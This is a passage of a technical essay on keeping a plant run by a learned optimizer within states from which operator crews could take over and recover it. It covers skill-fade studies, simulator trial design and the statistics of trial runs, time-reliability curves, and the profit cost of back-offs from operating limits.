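|---|---|---|---|---|---|
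| 4 years ago | 240 | All | 1/16 | 40% | 6 |
| 2 years ago | 160 | Half | 1/4 | 60% | 12 |
| 1 year ago | 80 | All | 1/2 | 80% | 32 |
| Total | 480 | | | | 50 |

Only 50 of the 4,000 hours gave the crews relevant experience. If four crews split those 50 hours evenly, each has about 12 hours.

Hours of steady running are weak evidence that a crew can rescue the plant, so recoveries need to be counted separately. Suppose operators have recovered the column by hand from six upsets in this region, four of them four years ago, one two years ago and one last year. With the same weights for age and staff turnover, the six recoveries count as 0.65 of one. Adding recoveries to the hours would hide this low count, because a long quiet period in manual could then make up for never having handled an upset.

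An engineer could search the logs for recoveries by looking for an alarm, followed by a switch to manual, and then the alarm clearing without a trip. Amazu and colleagues extracted similar events from the logs of a simulated formaldehyde plant and timed how long 92 participants took to switch a failed control to manual and to clear the alarm.

The measure's result depends heavily on $H$. If experience never faded, 208 hours would count, but if it lost half its value every three months, only about 4 would. Even 208 hours is only about 5% of the recorded total, so the measure can show that a region is much less familiar than the records suggest, but it is much less suited to certifying that a crew is ready.

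The measure is also wrong in three predictable ways. A valve left untouched in manual for a month would add 720 hours of supposed practice, so an hour should count only if an operator made a move. Data compression may have erased the smaller moves, which would make the count too low. And the measure would be close to zero for an emergency shutdown that the crew practices only on a simulator. Engineers can correct this last error by adding sessions from the training records, although nobody knows how many hours on the plant an hour on the simulator is worth.

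### How fast does the skill fade?

The choice of $H$ should rest on evidence about forgetting. Annette Kluge's group at Ruhr University Bochum has studied this with a simulated plant that separates waste water into fresh water and gas. In three experiments, Frank and Kluge taught a total of 240 engineering students to start up the plant (*Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, 2018). The basic procedure had 13 steps, such as opening a valve, waiting until a tank held 200 liters and opening the next valve.

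Training took two hours. A week later, some students had a refresher of about half an hour, and a week after that, everyone had to start the plant again without help. In the most effective refresher overall, students practiced the start-up four times with the manual at hand. The table gives the average amount of purified gas, in liters, after training and at the final test.

| Start-up procedure | No refresher | Practice refresher |
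|---|---|---|
| Fixed: the same 13 steps every time | 337 → 83 | 329 → 207 |
| Conditional: 13 steps, then an ending that depends on a heater temperature | 396 → 19 | 378 → 106 |
| Parallel: 13 steps, with a second task alongside | 490 → 44 | 435 → 294 |

These figures overstate the loss. The amount after training comes from each student's best attempt out of four, while the final amount comes from a single attempt. Students also had only three or four minutes and had to complete all 13 steps to produce much gas, so an early mistake could leave them with almost none. The number of mistakes is a fairer measure. Without a refresher, students made 11% of the possible mistakes after training on the fixed procedure and 53% two weeks later. The share rose from 25% to 67% on the conditional procedure and from 27% to 64% on the parallel one. On all three procedures, the share of possible mistakes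 that students avoided roughly halved in two weeks.

The conditional procedure is the closest to a takeover, because the right steps depend on the state of the plant. Students without a refresher lost the largest share of their output on this procedure, and refreshers were least reliable for it. Taken together, the three kinds of refresher did not significantly improve output on it. Students who had rehearsed it only through written exercises produced less than a liter on average.

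Stress may affect some parts of the job more than others. In *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*, Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) had 76 students start the same simulated plant two weeks after training. Before the test, some of the students went through a mock job interview and did mental arithmetic in front of an unfriendly panel. These students produced as much gas as the others but were worse at a second task, checking a tank level every 50 seconds. A crew under pressure might likewise complete the main recovery steps but miss a second problem developing elsewhere.

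All these participants were novices, and two weeks is much shorter than the gaps an optimizer can create. Experienced operators probably forget more slowly, so a two-week half-life would be too short for them. But Frank and Kluge note that job experience does not fully prevent the loss, and that time spent on the task matters more than years in the job. This supports counting hours of hand control instead of years of service. It also means a one-year half-life may not be cautious for a procedure that nobody has practiced.

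There is less evidence from people in the industry. *What should I do now?* reports that the chemical industry has no standard for refresher training comparable to those in aviation and shipping. In one of its two field studies, 24 trainee chemical technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after refreshing their emergency skills in virtual reality. They were closer to real operators than the engineering students were, but were still in training.

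### Letting software tune a familiar recipe

Engineers can start from the procedures operators already follow, instead of measuring which states operators know. Many batch processes follow an operating recipe, a fixed sequence of steps such as "raise the feed until the reactor holds a certain mass". Experts usually choose the numbers in the recipe from experience. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) keep the steps and use reinforcement learning to choose the numbers.

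The case study is a simulated industrial polymerization reactor. Its recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, including how fast to raise the feed, what temperature to aim for and when to move to the next phase. The software sets each parameter when the recipe calls for it, based on the reactor's current state, and ordinary control loops do the rest. The software therefore makes only 14 decisions per batch, whereas a policy that controls the reactor directly must make one at every control step.

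The tuned recipes finished a batch more than an hour faster on average than the same recipe with fixed, manually chosen numbers, and broke no limits in 50 test batches. Of 288 policies trained by direct reinforcement learning, only 58 completed all 50 batches, and the best of them was slower than the fixed recipe and outside the limits in 1.54% of the states it visited. Model predictive control with a perfect model of the reactor was the fastest. The recipe-tuning method has not yet been run on a real plant.

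The advantage for a crew is that the next steps are already written down. If the software fails mid-phase, the control loops can keep following its last settings, and operators know what should end the phase and what comes next. Brandner and Lucia also argue that the recipe should be safe if its parameters stay within ranges that experts have certified.

Operators can follow a familiar recipe and still face a reactor state they haven't seen before. Suppose the reaction uses up a fixed fraction of the unreacted monomer each minute. If the software doubles the feed rate, the reactor eventually holds twice as much unreacted monomer. If cooling then failed, the reaction could heat the contents by, say, 40°C instead of 20°C, even with the feed closed. The operators would be following the same step as always, but with a more dangerous reactor. The simulated reactor has a limit on the temperature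 its contents could reach in this way, which guards against the worst cases, but a batch within that limit may still be unlike any the crew has handled.

Six of the 14 parameters are controller gains, which determine how strongly a loop reacts to an error. If an operator changes the temperature set point during a tuned batch, the reactor could respond much faster or more slowly than usual. Certified ranges don't prevent this, because each parameter can be within its range while the combination is new. Going back to the standard values halfway through may not help either, because the reactor may by then be in a state the standard recipe has never passed through.

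*OperAItor* draws a similar distinction for AI agents limited to the kinds of command operators use, such as changing a set point or starting a standby pump. The plant can carry out any command that passes the software's checks, but the command may still not bring the process back or avoid a trip. Engineers who let software tune a recipe should therefore simulate the whole batch for the parameters it might choose, and compare the states the batch passes through with those in which the crew has recent hours of manual control and recoveries. If the batch leaves those states, engineers can narrow the parameter ranges or have the crew practice the new conditions before the software uses them.

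## How can one test whether crews can recover the states an optimizer chooses?

A plant can test crews directly on an operator training simulator, which runs a dynamic model of the plant behind a copy of the control-room displays. Engineers load a state that the optimizer chose, let a crew run the simulated plant from there, and then make the optimizer fail. Time budgets, reachability calculations and counts of past practice provide indirect evidence about a crew.

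### Running a trial

1. Draw the starting states. Most should come at random from the optimizer's operating records, so that the states where it spends the most time appear most often. If the optimizer is not yet in service, engineers can let it run the simulator and sample from that. They then add states near the suspected edge of the recoverable region. Each starting state must include the valve positions and any drift.
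2. Define recovery before the first run. For example, a crew might succeed if it reaches a known steady state or an orderly shutdown within 40 minutes and stays there for another 20, without crossing a safe operating limit or setting off a trip.
3. Use ordinary crews from every shift, at the smallest permitted size.
4. Let the plant run normally for a period that varies from run to run, then fail the optimizer without warning. In some runs, add a second fault, such as a sticking valve or a false flow reading. In a few runs, nothing should go wrong.
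5. Record when the crew detects the failure, when it takes the first correct action and when the plant is stable, along with every limit crossed and every trip.

Engineers should use the random states to estimate how often crews would fail in service, and analyze the added states separately to help locate the edge of the region from which crews can recover the plant.

Detection is hard to time because an observer can't tell whether an operator has noticed a reading. *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data* (Krois and Haas, 1985) reviews experiments on nuclear training simulators that instead timed how long crews took from the first sign of trouble to their first correct action. In later experiments, operators also wore microphones, which could help show when someone first mentions a problem.

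A recovery should be judged on more than speed. In *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues compared simulator runs with records from real plants and concluded that time alone was an unsatisfactory basis for assigning tasks to operators. Later experiments also measured how far crews let critical quantities stray, and for how long. For a process plant, the equivalent would be how many degrees a temperature rose above its limit and how many minutes it stayed there.

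### How many runs are enough?

If crews fail in a fraction $p$ of takeovers, the probability that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a trial without failures needs enough runs that

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05$$

Showing with 95% confidence that crews fail to recover the plant less than 10% of the time takes 29 runs without a failure, since $0.9^{29}$ is 0.047. Showing that they fail less than 1% of the time takes 299. A trial that allows some failures needs more runs.

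| Failures allowed | Runs to show a rate below 10% | Runs to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 |

Engineers should choose the row before they start. Extending a 29-run trial to 46 runs after a single failure would raise the chance of approving crews who fail one takeover in ten from under 5% to about 7%. Crews who fail 2% of takeovers have a 44% chance of failing the 29-run trial but only a 12% chance of failing the 61-run trial.

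The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but repeated runs with the same crew are not. Suppose one crew in ten misunderstands the cooling valve and fails every time, while the others never fail. The chance that all the runs succeed is 5% if 29 different crews do one run each, 66% if four crews do eight runs each, and 90% if one crew does all 29.

Real crews differ less sharply. A common approximation for the number of independent runs that a trial is worth is

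$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of runs per crew and $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of runs by the same crew. If $\rho$ is 0.3, the 32 runs by four crews are worth about ten.

Engineers at a plant with only four crews may not need to know how other crews would do. They can then test each crew separately, but they need 29 successful runs from each, or 116 in all, to show that every crew's failure rate is below 10%. Showing that every rate is below 1% would take 1,196 runs in all. Few plants could do that, so a plant whose crews must succeed in 99 takeovers out of 100 will have to rely partly on other evidence or on an automatic backup.

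### Drills in process plants

Some process companies already drill operators to justify counting their alarm responses as safeguards. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills of 12 responses at three companies. The person running the drill handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, usually with little warning, and timed the response. Average times ranged from 2.2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody failed.

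If all 98 drills were independent and tested the same skill, they would show a failure rate below about 3%. But each response had only 5 to 12 drills, and five successes show only that the rate is below 45%. The companies thought the responses similar enough to pool. Pooling is harder to defend for an optimizer's states, which may call for different responses. Operators also learned of the alarm from the card, so the drills did not test detection. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the error rate found in drills to allow for the stress of a real event.

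*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) describes a sampling plan for a unit with 20 operators and 130 alarms, or 2,600 operator-alarm pairs. Drilling every pair would take about 430 staff-hours a year. The plan instead drills 131 random pairs, which takes about an hour per operator, and rejects the whole set if eight or more fail. That threshold agrees with the binomial calculation for a 10% failure rate. To allow for stress, Bridges halves the threshold to four failures. This is slightly too lenient, because showing a drill failure rate below 5% with the same confidence would require rejecting the set at three failures.

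The average failure rate can also be low even if nobody can handle a few of the alarms. If every operator failed on five of the 130 alarms, the sample would average about five failures and would usually pass the unadjusted test. But an optimizer might spend most of its time in the states that correspond to those five alarms.

### Validating a control room with a few crews

Nuclear designers use integrated system validation to test a new control room as a whole, including its equipment, software and people. They follow NUREG-0711, the NRC's guidance for reviewing human factors. NuScale Power (2020), which designs small reactors, used three crews and 12 full-scope scenarios.

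The procedure in NuScale Power's *Human Factors Engineering Verification and Validation Implementation Plan* (2024) is a good model for a takeover trial. At least two crews run each scenario, each crew gets the scenarios in a different order, and a separate crew tries out the test beforehand. If a crew misses a pass-or-fail criterion, the designers must resolve the problem before the validation counts as complete.

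This kind of test finds design faults but can't establish a failure rate. Even if all three crews had run all 12 scenarios, the 36 runs would have come from only three crews. The plan states that statistical conclusions are limited, partly because each crew generally develops its own strategy. It relies on experts to judge the margin of error. A plant could also start with a few crews and deliberately difficult states. For example, if a crew fails because a composition estimate disappears when the optimizer goes offline, engineers can fix the display before they pay for a longer trial.

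A crew that takes over may also face a situation its procedures do not cover. A study for the NRC examined 38 simulator runs of two such emergencies, with up to 11 crews from each of two plants. In a number of cases, the crews handled what the procedures left out by assessing the situation and planning a response themselves. Engineers would still need to measure how often crews can recover this way from the states an optimizer chooses.

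None of these drills and simulator studies started from states that a learned optimizer had chosen. The drills tested chemical-plant operators but used cards instead of a running simulation. The experiment with AI suggestions used a running simulation of a formaldehyde plant, but its participants were students.

### From response times to a map

Besides a pass or a fail, each run yields the crew's response time, which shows how close the crew came to failing. The NRC's simulator program collected response times from 34 pressurized-water reactor crews across 21 event sequences and 24 boiling-water reactor crews across 10. Krois and Haas report that the times fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Crews left out about 5% of the required actions.

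From such times, engineers can draw a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that a crew has still not found the right response after a time $t$. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, fitted ten of these curves to the responses of 12 crews in eight simulated accidents at the LaSalle nuclear plant. Each has the form

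$$P(\text{no diagnosis by } t) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu - \log_{10} t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the time.

A curve fitted to diagnosis times can be extended beyond the slowest crew's time without 299 runs, but the resulting estimate can be very imprecise. In one case, crews had to operate equipment that had failed to start automatically. Their median diagnosis time was 2.3 minutes, and the curve gives a 0.14% chance of no diagnosis after 55 minutes. The 95% confidence limits on that chance run from 0.004% to 4.7%, a range of more than a thousandfold, because the curve was fitted to only 18 observations. These came from 12 crews, so some crews must have contributed more than one.

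Weston and colleagues first hoped to choose a curve from operators' and instructors' ratings of difficulty. The ratings were only weakly related to the time crews took to recognize a problem, and unrelated to the time they took to decide what to do. Asking experienced staff which states look recoverable is therefore a poor substitute for a trial.

To turn a curve into a map, engineers combine it with the time available from each state. In the one-state reactor, the crew must have full cooling working before the temperature reaches 15 K. Suppose crews in a trial take a median of 2 minutes to do this, and 5% of them take more than 10 minutes. (These figures are invented, but the spread is realistic. Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky (1982), in *Response times of nuclear power plant operations*, found that the 95th percentile averaged five times the median.)

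| Temperature at takeover | Time available | Chance of recovery | Chance if real responses take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 11.0 min | 96% | 85% |
| 8 K | 8.8 min | 93% | 79% |
| 10 K | 6.9 min | 90% | 71% |
| 13 K | 3.4 min | 70% | 43% |

If the plant requires a 90% chance of recovery, the optimizer has to stay below about 10 K, although the median crew could recover the reactor from 13 K. If the reactor trips before a crew acts, the crew's response time is unknown, but the fit has to include the run and treat that time as longer than the time available, because leaving the run out would make crews look faster than they are.

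With several variables, engineers can fit the pass-or-fail results directly by logistic regression:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \cdots + \beta_k x_k + c$$

Here $q$ is the probability of recovery, the $x_i$ describe the starting state, such as temperature, feed rate and valve position, and $c$ allows for differences between crews. The optimizer's boundary should follow the lower confidence limit on $q$ rather than the best estimate, so that the permitted region stays small where there have been few runs. Further runs are most useful where the best estimate meets the requirement but the lower limit does not. Frozen valves and drifting set points need separate maps because they leave the crew different amounts of time.

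### When the simulator is wrong about the plant

A simulator may be least accurate in the states under test, because its builders had little or no plant data from them. Suppose the simulated reactor uses the linear self-heating rate, while the real one follows the steeper curve from the earlier example. A crew that takes over at 8 K has 8.8 minutes on the simulator but 3.3 minutes in the plant. If the optimizer learned on the same simulator, it may have chosen the state because of the simulator's error.

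A method developed for the NRC checks a simulator before use and again throughout its life, as the plant changes and real upsets provide new data. An NRC audit plan (2016) also had NRC staff review the simulator's test results and its list of known deficiencies. To check the simulator at the states an optimizer chooses, engineers can make small planned changes on the plant near each group of starting states and compare the plant's response with the simulator's. They can also replay the crew's recorded moves on versions of the model with different behavior, such as weaker cooling or faster self-heating. If the recovery fails on a plausible version, the state needs more margin or a new run with that version. A replay is reliable only while the readings stay close to those the crew saw, since the crew might have responded differently to other readings.

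### Crews that expect trouble

Operators in a simulator know that something will probably go wrong. Krois and Haas describe a comparison in which experienced operators at boiling-water reactors responded six to seven times faster in the simulator than in the field. If real responses took six times as long as in the table's trial, a crew would have less than a 50% chance of recovering the reactor from 5 K.

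That factor is uncertain. Less experienced operators at pressurized-water reactors took as long in the simulator as in the field, or longer, and handwritten plant logs usually gave times only to the nearest minute. Krois and Haas call the findings suggestive, not conclusive. Beare and colleagues also report that operators in the field responded much more slowly to problems that developed gradually than to sudden ones, but in the simulator they did not. A simulator trial of takeovers could therefore underestimate response times most when an optimizer fails silently and lets the plant drift.

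Engineers can reduce this bias by including uneventful runs, making the timing unpredictable, and giving the crew its usual phone calls and paperwork. To measure the remaining bias, they can occasionally hand control of the real unit back to operators, from a state the operators can easily recover and with a backup controller ready. The engineers then compare the response times with those from the same exercise on the simulator and correct the map accordingly.

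A simulated shutdown also loses no production, so a crew may choose it sooner than it would on a real shift. NuScale Power lists the lack of conflict between production and safety as a possible difference between a test and real operation. If recovery in a trial depends on an early shutdown, the plant needs a written rule that tells operators when to shut down, and the trial should test whether crews follow it. The crew at Martinez had no such rule for the tube temperature.

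### Practice during the trial

Each run also trains the crew, so later results may be better than the crew would achieve in an unexpected takeover. Varying the order of the states between crews keeps this practice from always favoring the same states. Engineers can include the run number in the regression to estimate how much crews improve, and give most weight to each crew's first run. In the nuclear experiments, researchers also asked operators not to discuss the events with colleagues who had yet to take part.

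The timing of the trial also matters because skills fade without practice. A trial held the week after a refresher course tests crews at their best, while one held just before the next course is closer to the worst case that the optimizer's limits have to cover. If crews fail and the plant retrains them or changes the procedure, the next trial needs newly drawn states, since the crews will have rehearsed the old ones.

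## How much profit do the restrictions give up?

Engineers can use a map of the states from which crews can recover to set a boundary for the optimizer. Staying inside it usually reduces profit, because the plant has to back off from its most profitable operating point. For a small back-off, the hourly loss is the distance multiplied by the hourly profit lost per unit of distance.

### The price of a limit

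Suppose the optimizer minimizes the running cost $J(u)$ while keeping within every limit $\phi_i(u) \le 0$. An engineer then tightens each limit to $\phi_i(u) \le -b_i$, where $b_i$ is the back-off.

1. At the original optimum, the plant can cut its cost only by breaking an active limit. In symbols, $\nabla J = -\sum_i \lambda_i \nabla \phi_i$, with every $\lambda_i \ge 0$.
2. The back-off forces a move $\Delta u$ for which $\nabla \phi_i \cdot \Delta u = -b_i$ at each active limit.
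3. The running cost therefore rises by $\nabla J \cdot \Delta u$, which gives

$$\text{loss} \approx \sum_i \lambda_i b_i$$

The number $\lambda_i$ is called a Lagrange multiplier or shadow price. It is the extra profit the plant would make each hour if limit $i$ were one unit looser.

A limit that does not bind has a shadow price of zero. If a vessel runs best at 8 bar and its limit is 10 bar, the limit can be backed off by 2 bar without losing profit. The lower limit may still be useful, because it keeps the optimizer out of states it would enter only if prices or the feed changed.

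The formula becomes inaccurate when the back-off is large, because shadow prices change as the plant moves and other limits may start to bind. It also misses the profit lost by moving a variable whose best value lies between its limits. The profit curve is flat near such an optimum, so the first-order loss is zero and the loss grows with the square of the distance, which means that moving half as far loses a quarter as much profit.

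### An evaporator with a 95% margin

Process engineers have calculated back-offs since the early 1990s. Nabil, Narasimhan and Skogestad (2014), in *Profitable and dynamically feasible operating point selection for constrained processes*, report that Narraway, Perkins and Barton estimated them in 1991 from the largest disturbance expected over a range of frequencies. Two years later, Narraway and Perkins used the estimates to choose which variables to measure and which to adjust. Figueroa, Bahri and colleagues (1996), in *Economic impact of disturbances and uncertain parameters in chemical processes*, extended a related steady-state method to plants that change over time. They first calculated the penalty without any control, then how much of it various control schemes could recover.

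Later methods treat disturbances as random, so the plant's state varies around its set point within an ellipsoid whose size depends on the disturbances and the controller. The back-off from a limit is a multiple of the standard deviation in that direction, about two for 95% confidence. A controller that halves the standard deviation therefore halves the back-off. Nabil and colleagues choose the controller and the operating point together, so that variation is smallest where it would reduce profit most.

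One case is a simulated evaporator that concentrates a liquid. The product must contain at least 35% of the dissolved material, and the steam pressure must not exceed 400 kPa. Without disturbances, the best operating point earns \$693.41 an hour. With disturbances of about 10%, the set point for the product must rise to 35.26%, and profit falls to \$634.76, a loss of \$58.65 an hour or 8.5%. The shadow price of the product limit is \$229.36 an hour per percentage point, so the first-order formula gives a loss of about \$60 an hour.

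The evaporator has one degree of freedom that no limit fixes, so the calculation also needs a quadratic term. When Nabil and colleagues left it out, the recommended cooling-water flow dropped from 231 kg a minute to almost nothing, which they call unrealistic. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) found in *Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control at Back-off Operating Point* that when limits leave a degree of freedom unfixed, the calculated point is optimal for a linear controller but not for model predictive control. If limits fix every degree of freedom, the point is optimal for both.

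All these back-offs assume that the controller keeps working. The evaporator gives an idea of the cost without one. If the flows stay frozen, the product has to be at 39.75% to stay above 35% through the same disturbances. This back-off is 18 times as large and turns the profit into a loss of \$414.92 an hour, which no plant would accept to protect a product specification. A crew that takes over within minutes needs a back-off between the two, so a faster response lets the plant keep more of its profit.

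Back-offs for disturbances also tend not to tighten valve limits. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) tightens the limits on the plant's state but not on its inputs, because an input limit is usually a real limit of the equipment. That makes sense while the controller is working, but a back-off for takeovers should also reserve some valve travel, as shown by the earlier example of the reactor with its cooling valve almost fully open.

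### Choosing the chance of breaking a limit

In reinforcement learning, engineers can set back-offs through a chance constraint, which allows the plant to break its limits only with a chosen small probability $\alpha$:

$$P(\text{every limit holds for the whole batch}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, tune the back-offs to meet such a target:

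1. Train a policy with no back-off.
2. Simulate many batches under it, and set each initial back-off from how far the constrained quantity strays above its average.
3. Multiply the back-offs by trial factors, retrain the policy and count the batches that stay within limits.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the true share of such batches.
5. Adjust the factors until this bound is as close as possible to $1 - \alpha$.

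The last step affects profit because a bound far above the target means the policy gives up more product than it needs to. In the tests, the search took at most 13 rounds.

The tests used a simulated bioreactor in which cyanobacteria make a blue pigment. One case assumed the equations were known but their parameters were uncertain, while the other used only a statistical model fitted to eight simulated batches.

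| | Known equations | Model from eight batches |
|---|---|---|
| Target share of batches within limits | 99% | 95% |
| Share without back-offs | 51% | 24% |
| Share with back-offs | 100% | 97% |
| Final product concentration without back-offs | 0.167 | 0.171 |
| Final product concentration with back-offs | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Product given up | 2.4% | 10.5% |

The case with the looser target gave up more product. The disturbances also differed between the cases, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a poor model probably accounts for part of the gap. In *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021) base the back-off directly on the model's uncertainty, so more data can raise profit by shrinking the back-off.

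Other methods show similar gains in safety. In *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020), back-offs reduced the probability of breaking a limit from 24% to 1%. Conventional model predictive control with nominal parameters had a 12% probability of breaking one limit and a 53% probability of breaking another, so it needs a margin too. In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), a controller without chance constraints kept breaking limits by large amounts in later batches, even though its data included earlier violations. With a 95% chance constraint, it broke none in the first batch of 20 simulations, though 20 clean runs show only that the failure rate is below about 14%.

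To keep the plant in states from which operators could take over and recover it, an engineer would set the chance constraint on the boundary of the recoverable region, because a constraint on the plant's ordinary limits doesn't protect their ability to do so. The tuned back-off would then control how often the optimizer moves the plant into states that the operators could not handle.

Restrictions also cost money when they hand the plant to a more conservative controller. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a trained policy is safe enough to use and falls back on conventional control if the answer is uncertain. In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, the fallback ran 11.4% of episodes, compared with 20.2% when the check was based on disagreement between models. The paper reports no profit figures. If an optimizer earned \$100 an hour more than its fallback,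 using the fallback that often would cost an average of \$11.40 an hour with the first check and \$20.20 with the second.

### Margins that operators already take

Many plants already lose profit to back-offs that no engineer calculated, because operators can tighten a controller's limits from the control room. In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on the main distillation column of a refinery's catalytic cracking unit. For each hour over two days, they compared the controller's documented limits with those the operators had set.

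In the hour they describe in detail, eight of the 58 limits were binding. They set aside one that the plant was already exceeding. Four of the other seven were at their documented values, and operators had tightened three:

| Limit | Documented | Set by operators | Shadow price | Price × distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled variable 20 | 369 | 368 | 9,999 | about 10,000 |
| Controlled variable 8 | 326 | 316 | 9,999 | about 100,000 |
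| Controlled variable 1 | 195 | 191.5 | 100 | 350 |

The shadow prices are in units of the controller's cost function, not dollars, because that function includes penalties for crossing soft limits. The last column applies the first-order formula. Two of the limits have the same shadow price, but restricting one raises the cost function ten times as much because operators moved it ten times as far. Recalculating the optimum with each documented limit restored changed the price by about 7% for variable 1 and not at all for the other two, so the first-order formula is accurate enough for changes of this size.

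Operators usually tighten a limit to steady part of the process during a disturbance, and are supposed to restore it afterwards. They restored one of the three limits after 12 hours. Vargan and colleagues recommend returning all three to their documented values. To keep the plant recoverable, someone should first ask the operators why they moved the limits. They may have forgotten to restore a limit, or they may have kept it tight because they don't feel able to handle the process beyond it.

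If operators keep tightening the limits, they can remove all of the optimizer's benefit. In *Switching off*, an article in *The Chemical Engineer*, control consultant Boder recalls a refinery where a large optimizer had been off for quite a while. Operators had gradually tightened the limits on most flows, temperatures and pressures until the optimizer had nothing left to adjust. Boder calls this the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

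He says most plants let operators change the limits freely, while a few lock many of them, leaving operators able only to switch the controller on or off and change essential limits. Locking prevents clamping, and if operators then switch the controller off, engineers have to deal with the cause. But an operator who is uneasy about one variable then has little choice but to take over the whole unit. A compromise would be to let operators tighten any limit for one shift, while recording the reason and showing them the hourly cost.

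### Google's narrow operating range

When Google let AI control data-center cooling, it deliberately held the system to a narrower operating range than it could have, acknowledging a trade-off between risk and energy savings (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of possible actions and carried out the best one that met its safety constraints. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then took over.

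Even in the narrow range, energy used per unit of cooling improved on historical performance by 12% at launch and by around 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao credited the growing amount of data and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. They report no comparison with a wider range, so the figures don't show how much the restriction reduced savings. They do show that a restricted optimizer can still save a substantial amount of energy, and that its early savings may be a poor guide to its later ones.

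*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm similar to Google's that was used at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. The algorithm discards an action if the predicted measurement, plus a multiple of the disagreement among its models, would exceed a limit. The added term acts as an automatic back-off from the limit. It shrinks as the models learn and begin to agree, so savings might grow without anyone moving the limit.

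The system used 9% less energy than the existing controller at one site and 13% less at the other, in three-month trials in which the system and the existing controller ran on alternate days. It was subject to 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on measurements. Some combinations of constraints left no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the existing controller violated them too, so the engineers revised the constraints with the building-management company. Savings were smaller on hot days with heavy loads, when the equipment ran near capacity and there was less to optimize.

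*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats these results as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) also cautions that reported savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site could achieve. A plant therefore has to estimate for itself how much profit its restrictions give up.

### Pricing the reactor

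Suppose each extra kelvin of operating temperature in the one-state reactor earns \$20 an hour, up to the point of no return at 15 K. (All the prices in this example are invented.) At 8,000 operating hours a year, each kelvin of back-off costs \$160,000 a year.

The table shows what the temperature limits cost for different delays. The limits are calculated as before, for a failure that coincides with the worst disturbance. If a lost takeover costs \$5 million, the number of lost takeovers a restriction must prevent each year to pay for itself is its yearly cost divided by \$5 million.

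| Delay before full cooling | Highest permitted temperature | Cost of the back-off per year | Lost takeovers it must prevent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute (an automatic backup) | 14.5 K | \$0.08 million | 0.02 |
| 5 minutes | 11.8 K | \$0.52 million | 0.10 |
| 10 minutes | 6.4 K | \$1.37 million | 0.27 |

The 10-minute restriction thus pays for itself if it prevents more than about one lost takeover every four years. If an optimizer failed once a month and one failure in 40 coincided with a severe disturbance, the crew would face 0.3 severe takeovers a year. The restriction would barely pay for itself if the crew would lose all of them at 15 K.

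Cutting the delay from ten minutes to five is worth about \$860,000 a year. The first minute saved is worth the most, because the reactor heats itself. Cutting the delay from ten minutes to nine is worth \$207,000 a year, while cutting it from five to four is worth \$126,000.

Because a crew's response time varies, a plant can also choose a temperature between these limits. The next table uses the chances of recovery from the invented simulator trial in the previous section. Those chances fell from 96% at 5 K to 70% at 13 K. At 15 K, the crew always fails because it has no time to respond. Each entry adds the cost of the back-off to the expected cost of failed takeovers, in millions of dollars a year.

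| Operating temperature | 0.3 severe takeovers a year | 1 a year | 3 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 K | 1.50 | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| 13 K | **0.77** | 1.82 | 4.82 |
| 10 K | 0.95 | **1.30** | 2.30 |
| 8 K | 1.23 | 1.47 | **2.17** |
| 5 K | 1.66 | 1.80 | 2.20 |

Running at 15 K is a poor choice even with only 0.3 severe takeovers a year, because the first 2 K of back-off prevent most of the losses. Each further kelvin costs just as much but prevents fewer losses. When severe takeovers are frequent, the total cost hardly changes between 5 and 10 K, so a cautious choice gives up little profit.

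The result also depends on the assumption that profit rises steadily up to 15 K. Suppose profit peaked at 12 K instead, and was \$2 an hour lower at 1 K from the peak and \$8 an hour lower at 2 K. The 5-minute limit would then cost about 10 cents an hour. The 10-minute limit would cost about \$63 an hour, or \$0.5 million a year instead of \$1.37 million. Engineers should therefore measure how profit changes near a proposed boundary, preferably with small planned moves on the plant, before arguing about the restriction.

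### Costs missing from the sum

The \$5 million covers damage and lost production, not injuries. Engineers should not weigh a risk to people against profit from a hotter reactor. They should first exclude every operating point at which that risk is unacceptable, then use the calculation to choose among the rest.

A restricted reactor should also trip less often while the optimizer is working, because a false reading or an unusually large disturbance is less likely to push it to 25 K. If the 10-minute restriction prevented two such trips a year at \$200,000 each, it would need to prevent only 0.19 lost takeovers a year to pay for itself.

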